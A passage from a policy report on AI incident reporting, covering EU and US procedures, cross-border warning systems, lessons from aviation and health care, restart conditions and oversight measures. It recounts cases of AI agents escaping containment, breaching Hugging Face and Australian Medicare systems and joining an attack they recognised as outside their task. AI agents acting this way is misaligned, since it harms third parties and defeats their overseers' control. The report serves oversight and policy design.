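A workable rule would give the lead to whichever authority can stop the most serious harm soonest. In the altered dosing case, the health regulator would lead because it can instruct 400 hospitals. If the intruder had only copied records and was still in the system, the cyber agency would lead. The AI authority should lead when one model fails in several sectors at once, because no sector regulator would see the whole problem. The other agencies would keep their powers but warn the lead authority before using them, and a committee could settle any remaining disputes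 once the danger had passed.

### When one EU country restricts an AI system

The Article 79 procedure can involve two notices to the Commission and the other member states. A national authority sends the first if it finds that a breach extends beyond its borders, explaining what it has required the company to do. It sends the second if it then has to restrict or ban the system. The second notice identifies the system and gives its origin and supply chain, the alleged breach, the risk, the length of the restriction and the company's arguments.

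The other countries and the Commission can then object. The European Commission's *Article 81* sets out what happens next.

| Step | Ordinary breach | Banned AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time to object, from the second notice | 3 months | 30 days |
| Time for the Commission to decide, from the same notice | 6 months | 60 days |

The Commission consults the authority and the company before it decides. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system too, for example by having it withdrawn. If it finds the measure unjustified, the first country must lift it. If the system followed a technical standard that was itself at fault, the Commission also starts the procedure for challenging the standard.

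If nobody objects in time, the other countries must act without undue delay. A single objection can double the wait. The company may also have had up to 15 working days to correct the problem before the second notice, so a contested case can take almost seven months.

That is too slow for a continuing danger. If a second country used the dosing tool on the same scale, the tool would approve about 180 dangerous doses there in three months and 360 in six. But the second country does not have to wait. It can treat the first notice as a reason to evaluate the system, then impose its own restriction. The Article 81 procedure is better understood as a way to keep the EU market uniform after the emergency.

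### When the AI Office leads instead

In 2026 the EU changed this arrangement for some AI systems by giving its AI Office exclusive powers over them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the exclusive powers apply from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert. They cover AI on the largest online platforms, as well as systems such as ChatGPT that run on their developer's own model. This second group excludes AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, and some systems used by banks, police forces and courts.

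Developers of high-risk systems in this group will report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, the Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is located. The provision does not mention the country where the harm occurred. If an American company had its representative in Ireland and its system injured someone in Poland, the Office would have to tell the Irish authority. It should also tell the Polish authority, which is more likely to be able to reach the victim and warn others.

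A national authority that suspects a breach in this group can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The Office has four months to say whether it intends to act. Marcelin found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points as of March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

The arrangement avoids 27 conflicting decisions about one chatbot, but it removes the safeguard of letting each country act on its own. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok under their own laws. An EU country that wanted to block it under the AI Act would have to ask the AI Office, because Grok is built into X, one of the largest platforms, though the country could still try other laws. Data protection law offers a better model, since it lets a national authority impose urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months even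 when another authority leads the case. A similar exception in the AI Act would let a country protect its own residents while the Office considered the case.

### Replacing a state report with a federal one

A developer in the United States may soon face reporting rules from several states and the federal government. California and New York have each written a clause that could reduce the duplication.

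In California, the emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. Under the statute, as published on Counsel Stack, the federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office. After that, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting the state's, and failing to meet it breaks California law. Federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become binding on a developer that chose it.

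New York's financial regulator, which will receive the reports there, can approve federal alternatives on similar terms. After the governor signed the law in March 2026, the law firm Davis Polk noted that no such federal standard existed yet.

Reports under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA would be a doubtful substitute for the states' own reports. The guidance's definition leaves out thefts of model weights by people, which the states require developers to report if they result in death or injury. A regulator could accept the federal report for control incidents only and keep its own form for the rest.

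Developers that use New York's clause must send the state copies of the reports that the federal standard requires. California's clause does not require the federal standard to include any reporting to the state, so the emergency office could stop receiving reports of incidents it now has a duty to review. New York's version is better, because sending a copy takes the company almost no work.

### What agencies may share with one another

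An agency often needs a legal gateway, a provision that lets it give another body information it received in confidence. The table shows the main gateways for AI incident reports.

| Who holds the report | Who may receive it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office or attorney general | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | The sender must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security |
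| New York's financial regulator | Other government bodies, including the state's attorney general | It may share but does not have to |
| EU authorities | Other EU authorities | Confidentiality, with extra protection for police, border and asylum work |
| EU authorities | Regulators outside the EU | Only under a confidentiality agreement |

California's list does not mention foreign governments, and "appropriate state agencies" probably means California's own agencies. If a developer reported an incident that affected Australia, the emergency office would probably have to send the report to the federal government and rely on officials there to pass it on.

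Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal models. Such an assessment could contain early evidence of a national security problem, but a state agency may lack the expertise to recognise it or the power to act on it. They argue that most of the work of reporting is done once the information exists, so keeping it in one office is a waste. Each additional recipient does make a leak more likely, and competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know about the models these assessments describe. That risk is a reason to limit how many people in the federal government can read the assessments, but it hardly justifies withholding them from the whole federal government.

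In the EU, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. An equality authority examining a biased benefits system would then not have to investigate the software without help.

Other EU rules are more restrictive. The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, it may use information it obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. In a case like Grok's, a company could refuse, and officials would have to ask for the same documents twice. The rule stops the Commission from using a narrow request to search for unrelated offences, but an exception for urgent risks to health or safety would be reasonable.

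*Article 78* of the AI Act also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This protects trade secrets but can make it harder to connect an old incident with a new one. Authorities could keep a short record of the model version, the fault and the date, and delete the rest. The article still lets them issue warnings, including across borders, so confidentiality is a weak reason for not telling another country about a danger.

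A label on a report can prevent some arguments about what recipients may do with it. Cybersecurity agencies use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose markings range from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The federal guidance on AI incidents carries the clear marking. An agency could mark each part of an incident report separately, so that a hospital receives the warning without the details of the attack.

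### How countries warn one another about nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident on the evening of 28 April 1986, more than two days after the explosion and hours after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. In September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later.

The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another country's radiological safety. The country responsible must notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and the IAEA itself. It must give the time, the place and the nature of the accident. It must then supply what it has on:

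- the facility and the likely cause
- how the accident may develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- the weather and the results of radiation monitoring
- the measures planned or taken to protect people nearby.

Each country names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one available around the clock. An affected country can ask for more information, and the responsible country should answer as promptly as it reasonably can.

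The convention has several gaps. It requires countries to notify others "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. It also sets no numerical threshold for when a release matters abroad, so the country with the most reason to hide a release is the first to judge whether it must report it. Countries can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and there is no fixed penalty for a country that fails to report an accident it should have.

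An AI version could use a clearer trigger, such as an AI system entering or damaging a computer system in another country, and set a 24-hour deadline. But a convention binds governments, which can report only what they know. The United States has no clear federal duty on developers to report escaped agents, so it could comply fully and still have nothing to report. Countries therefore need to establish domestic reporting duties first.

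### How aviation authorities share a warning and still decide alone

Aviation rules divide responsibility between the country that certified an aircraft's design and the countries where airlines register it. Under Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, a country that registers its first aircraft of a type notifies the country of design. The country of design must send the registering country all mandatory safety information about the type, such as an order to inspect a part. The registering country can adopt the measure or assess the problem and choose a different one, and it sends any mandatory safety information it issues to the country of design.

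The country where a product was designed has the engineering records and access to the manufacturer, so it is usually best placed to understand a fault. But it may be reluctant to restrict an important national company. Other countries' right to act alone is a check on that reluctance. China and the EU, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did.

The United States would be the country of design for many frontier models, but two parts of the aviation system are missing. No US agency certifies the models, so none has a file on each one. Other countries do not register the models in use, so a US agency would not know which countries to warn. It could instead warn every participating country. A list of countries where a model is used would not be enough anyway, because an agent can cause harm in a country where nobody uses it. The Medicare breach in Australia, for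 example, came from a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes.

### What exists for AI across borders

The OECD's reporting framework gives governments a common form but does not require them to share completed forms with each other. Government AI institutes, including those of the United States, the UK and Japan, formed an international network in November 2024, and its early work focused mainly on testing models together. The institutes have the right expertise to receive technical warnings, but Australia's institute heard of the Medicare breach late.

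Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential reports with foreign regulators under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality, but it does not create any such agreement. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena treated a shared system between the United States and its allies as something still to be built. They expect it to have upfront costs but a small regulatory burden, since the European AI Office will receive the information anyway.

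In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Hatz finds that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. The IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. A warning system would be much easier to create than an oversight body, because two countries can exchange telephone numbers and agree on a reporting form despite these problems.

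Financial regulators could build a separate channel for AI incidents. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, found that public AI databases were missing several automated-trading incidents, partly because banks report them to regulators in confidence. They propose a global database that only regulators can add to. It would cover AI-driven trades that moved a price by more than 5%, or that pushed trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. To protect the firms, it would give figures as percentages and leave out dates.

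Gupta and colleagues tested the design on 2,999 invented incidents and found that the type of AI system influenced trading behaviour more than the location did. Patterns in invented data partly reflect the assumptions behind them, so the test shows that analysts could use the format but provides little evidence about real markets. Because the design leaves out dates, two regulators could not tell whether they had reported the same event, and no one could use the database to contain a fault that was still spreading. The database would suit long-term learning, with a separate confidential channel for emergencies.

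US and Chinese officials held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In October 2026, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, listed dialogue with China among the priorities for the White House task force, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). This suggests that any existing contact falls short of what specialists want, though governments do not announce every channel.

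### Secrecy and rivalry

The White House task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, calls incident reporting a national security obligation (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). That could bring reports quickly to people who understand foreign threats. It could also lead officials to classify the reports, and then a hospital regulator or an allied government might be unable to read a warning it needs. Companies could reduce this problem by keeping sensitive details out of the first notice and putting them in an annex.

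Rivalry is harder to overcome, because a report about an unreleased model can reveal what the model can do. Hatz cites work by Ding (2024) on US cooperation over nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex safety technology required close technical contact and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. A warning can reveal much less than that. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and neither has to explain how the missile works. The United States and China could start with equally narrow notices, for example that an AI agent has escaped and may be attacking systems in the other country. The country receiving the notice might still suspect a deliberate attack, but it would be more suspicious if it had received no notice and discovered the agent itself.

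Allied countries could go further without waiting for China. Suppose the United States had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of recording it, and had agreed to pass such reports to Australia within a day. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a staffed Australian contact point would have received the report by 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI's email. The company should still have to tell the victim directly, in case US officials decide the report is too sensitive to send.

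## Closing the case and checking that the system works

In January 2024 gas leaked from a pipe coupling in Jackson, Mississippi, and the explosion killed one person and destroyed a house. Three days later another coupling leaked, and a second explosion destroyed two more houses less than a mile away. Repairing the first leak would not have prevented the second explosion. The gas company then searched the city, found 2,206 underground leaks by April 2025 and reported that it had repaired them all, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

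The cause of an AI incident can also exist elsewhere, so an agency should keep the case open until someone has shown that the fix works and until other organisations with the same weakness have heard about it.

### The plan and the proof

The developer's plan can be short, but it should name the cause and list each change with the person responsible, the date, and a test that would show if the change had failed. GovAI wants the law to require such plans and wants someone to check whether developers carry them out.

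Some fixes are stronger because they remove a judgement that a tired worker could get wrong. In 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people on board, because a missing lock ring had let part of the flight controls unscrew. Mechanics used to judge whether an old ring was still fit to use. The manufacturer's manual now requires them to replace the ring whenever they disassemble or repair the part, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

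For AI agents, the equivalent is to cut off a network route instead of telling them not to use it. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task, so another instruction would have been a weak fix.

Showing that a rare fault has gone takes many trials. If a system completes n independent trials without an error, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. The invented dosing tool made one dangerous error in every 200,000 orders. Showing that it had improved at all would take 600,000 error-free orders, or a day and a half of use across 400 hospitals. Showing that the error rate had fallen to a tenth of its old level would take 6 million error-free orders, or 15 days.

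Pharmacists would have to keep checking every order during that time, since otherwise nobody would see the errors. The developer could also run the repaired tool on the 600,000 past orders, but that is weaker evidence because the developer may have adjusted the tool to correct just those three errors. If all three involved one drug, the test should include many new orders for that drug.

### Conditions for restarting

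The federal guidance of October 2026 asks companies to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. The controls that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend for preparing a test can also serve as a checklist for restarting one:

- Agents can reach only the systems and tools that their task needs, and any network traffic passes through a monitored gateway.
- Each run uses fresh infrastructure where possible, and agents can communicate only through the intended channels.
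- Staff can quickly block or shut down the agents.
- People and AI systems have tried to break the controls.

If someone had tried to get out of OpenAI's test environment before the tests resumed on 7 July, they might have found the route that agents used the next day. But the agents were very good at finding such routes, so the person might still have missed it, which is a reason to restart tests with a few agents and close monitoring.

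The return of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how specific restart conditions can be. In November 2020 the FAA required airlines to install new software, change some wiring, test the sensors that had contributed to the crashes, and fly each aircraft without passengers before putting it back into service. It also required new training for pilots. Inspectors could verify that an airline had met each requirement.

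The team running an AI test usually has a deadline, so someone outside that team should approve the restart. If a public body has suspended the system, the suspension order should state the restart conditions from the beginning, so the developer knows what it has to prove.

### Telling the public and other developers

The last of the ten federal practices is to share information publicly. A useful account explains what happened, which safeguards failed, what the company changed, how it tested the change and what it still does not know.

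Other developers should receive a warning before that account is ready. Any company that gives agents impossible tasks, or lets them share software through which they can find one another, could have the same problem as OpenAI. It could check within a day if told what to look for. According to GovAI, EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

Public databases cannot fill this gap by themselves. Wei and Heim report that existing AI incident databases often lack the information needed for safety learning, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. They contrast this with a US database of dam incidents, which collects material from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. Eight of the nine industries they studied have reporting systems as well as independent databases.

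### How aviation tracks its recommendations

The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, so the agency relies on a duty to reply. *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, a section of the U.S. Code available on FindLaw, gives the secretary 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing and say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts. If the department adopts only part of a recommendation, the reply must also give reasons for rejecting the rest. An internal order from the Department of Transportation (DOT, 2026) shortens the limit to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

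An NTSB recommendation keeps the status "Open—Await Response" until the recipient explains what it has done or plans to do, according to the board's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. The board then judges the answer and follows progress until it closes the recommendation, usually after several years. The FAA keeps a database of the recommendations it has received and its replies, so anyone studying a later crash can look up what the agency refused to do and why.

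In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations across all kinds of transport, 14 of them urgent. It closed 67 because the recipient had taken acceptable action and nine because the recipient had not, which gives an acceptance rate of 88%.

That rate is too favourable because it leaves out recommendations that stay open without action. Other counts are worse. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them after another crash. The US rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

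The investigation of the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter in Washington, which killed 67 people, led to both quick action and delay. The transport secretary acted immediately on the National Transportation Safety Board's urgent recommendations that March. But six months after the board issued 50 more in its final report, Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps". Congress had not yet agreed on a final bill.

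An AI agency could easily copy the duty to reply, even before it has the power to give orders. It should set a shorter deadline. The board closed the seaplane recommendations more than three and a half years after the crash, and an AI developer could replace its model several times in that period. The agency should also calculate the acceptance rate for all recommendations issued in a given year, including those still open. If a developer refuses and the danger is serious, the agency should pass the case to a body that can compel it to act.

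### Whether reporting reduces harm

Flying has become far safer since aviation reporting systems began, but it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from reporting. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

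The crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974 shows why it is hard to isolate a reporting system's effect on safety. The crash led to NASA's reporting system, but the FAA also soon required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Later decades brought better engines and simulators, collision-avoidance equipment, training in teamwork and stricter regulation. All of these could have prevented crashes, and they were introduced over the same years in which millions of reports were filed.

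The better evidence for aviation reporting comes from individual cases in which a report or investigation led to a specific repair. These cases support the claim that reporting helps, but they can't be used to estimate how many lives it saves. Similarly, the NTSB's chair wrote in the 2025 annual report that the board's full impact can be hard to quantify, because it measures success "in what does not occur".

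Health care tried to copy aviation. England and Wales set up a national reporting system for patient safety in 2003, and by the late 2010s it was receiving about two million reports a year. But in one English hospital, reporting missed most harm. In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, Sari and colleagues (2007) reviewed the records of 1,006 admissions and found 110 in which a safety incident had harmed the patient. The hospital's reporting system had picked up six of them.

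American hospitals had similar results. In 2012 the health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. A follow-up in 2025 found that hospitals still missed about half of such events. Few of the events they captured led to improvements.

Carl Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had focused too much on collecting large numbers of reports and too little on investigating them and organising improvements.

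**Capacity to analyse reports.** NASA's analysts read every aviation report, roughly 120,000 a year. The English and Welsh patient safety system received about 16 times as many. Its national reviewers concentrated on deaths and severe harm, so most other reports got little attention outside the hospital that sent them.

**Feedback.** Pilots can read published lessons from other people's reports. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans and colleagues, 2006) surveyed doctors and nurses in Australian hospitals. About 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses named lack of feedback as a barrier to reporting.

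**Authority to change practice.** NASA's alerts go to organisations that can fix the hazard, but a nurse who notices that two drugs have confusingly similar packaging usually reports it to a manager who cannot change the packaging.

This comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because hospitals also differ from airlines in ways unrelated to reporting. Their patients are already ill, for example, and it can be hard to tell whether an error or the disease harmed them.

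Kesari's study of US data-breach laws is better evidence of cause and effect because states with different laws can be compared. However, it concerns reporting for accountability, not for shared learning.

AI could produce about as many incident reports as health care, but as in aviation, few companies would have to act on them. A developer can, within a day, change every copy of a model it hosts, so authority to change practice should be easier to arrange than in hospitals. Analysis is more likely to be the bottleneck. An agency that can study 500 cases properly would probably prevent more harm by choosing those 500 well than by collecting 50,000 reports.

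### What an overseer can measure

A legislature or auditor can check an AI incident system with four measures. Each can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to notice | The median and the slowest cases, split at the date of discovery | A thorough search for old incidents makes it look worse |
| Incidents first learned from elsewhere | The share that the agency learned of from the press, victims or researchers before any report from the developer | It misses incidents that nobody has discovered |
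| Reports leading to a verified fix | The share of reports needing a fix for which somebody outside the developer's team has tested it | Recent cases need time, so it should cover only reports at least six months old |
| Repeat incidents | The number with the same cause as a closed case | A narrow definition of "same cause" hides repeats |

The first measure gives a poor result for 2026, with a median delay of 82 days across four cases. OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after its agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip after 81 days, OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach after 83, and Anthropic told the State Department about the first visa application after at least 130. In all four cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew what its agents had done.

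On the second measure, developers were the first to disclose these last three incidents. Hugging Face disclosed its own breach and Reuters first reported the German wiki incident, so two of the five disclosures came from someone other than the developer. Five well-known cases are not a fair sample, but an agency could calculate the same share across all the incidents it knows about.

The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme is a cautionary example for the third. In the 2014 audit, at most 30% of the sampled disclosures could have counted as verified fixes, because inspectors had recorded no follow-up for the rest.

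### Why a rising count may be good news

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in one year and people report 10% of them, so the agency receives 100 reports. The next year incidents fall to 800, but a better form and legal protection raise the share to 25%. The agency receives 200 reports, twice as many as the year before, although incidents have fallen by a fifth.

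If a minister treats the higher count as a failure, companies will learn to report less. But a rising count can also mean more harm, so the agency needs to estimate how many incidents it misses. It can do this by comparing two independent sources. If A incidents appear in one source, B in the other, and C in both, the total is roughly A × B / C.

Sari and colleagues' hospital study shows how to estimate the total number of incidents from two overlapping sources. The review of patient records found 303 incidents, including some that caused no harm. The reporting system found 54, and 33 appeared in both. The estimated total is 303 × 54 / 33, or about 496, so staff had reported about 11% of incidents. If both sources tend to find the same obvious cases, the true total is higher and the reported share lower.

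An AI agency could compare reports from developers with reports from victims and deployers, but staff could match them only if both name the model and the affected system. The agency should also track the most serious incidents separately. People are less likely to overlook a death than a near miss, so a rise in reported deaths is harder to attribute to better reporting.

### Exercises

Serious incidents may be rare in some years, so an agency also has to practise responding to them. In June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). A second exercise tested a draft playbook for cooperation between government and industry, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative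 (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

Practising the response to an incident need not take long. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) describes a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An hour-long exercise can reveal unclear responsibilities, such as two officials each expecting the other to telephone the developer, but it is too short to test whether the developer can find and preserve the right logs.

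The October guidance recommends drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Exercises probably neglect recovery most often, because participants want to leave once the simulated attack has stopped. A good AI exercise would continue until a tired team has to decide whether the developer may restart. The first notice could contain a mistake, as OpenAI's did about credentials, to test whether anyone checks it.

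The agency should then publish what went wrong in the exercise and use the next one to test whether those problems remain. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on a national exercise, draws its findings from the planning stage, observations on the day, questionnaires and later meetings.

### The first official reports

NIST published its report on the May 2026 workshop on 2 November. NIST says its priorities include updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, exploring new resources for model developers, and working on monitoring, evidence and information sharing. *AI Incident Management*, NIST's slides from the workshop, divides the planned work into one part on attacks on AI systems and another on harm from misuse or malfunction. The second part matters more for escaped agents, since the existing cybersecurity guidance was written mainly with attackers in mind.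 The announced priorities do not include measuring whether this work reduces harm.

California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, and the state lists another for each year after that. New York's law also provides for yearly reports, but its reporting duty starts only in January 2027, so a report covering a full year cannot appear before 2028.

A count of zero in the first figures would reflect how narrow California's definition is, not how safe the models were, since even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. The reports would be more useful if they also gave the four measures above and described at least one change that resulted from an incident.

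### Signs of a system that only collects paper

An overseer can often recognise a failing system without any statistics, by asking to see ten closed cases. These signs should cause concern:

- Staff closed the cases when the developer's plan arrived, and nobody tested the fix.
- Nobody telephoned the people who sent the reports, and they never learned what happened next.
- Most of the fixes are reminders, extra training or new instructions to the model.
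- The agency cannot name a product, test procedure or rule that changed because of a report.
- Unread reports pile up, but managers still set targets for receiving more.
- A large developer has reported nothing for a year, and nobody has asked why.
- The same fault appears in two cases, and the staff who handled them did not know.

A developer that reports no incidents is the easiest of these to misread, because it may have had none or may not be looking for them. An agency can tell which by asking how the company searches its logs and what the last search found.
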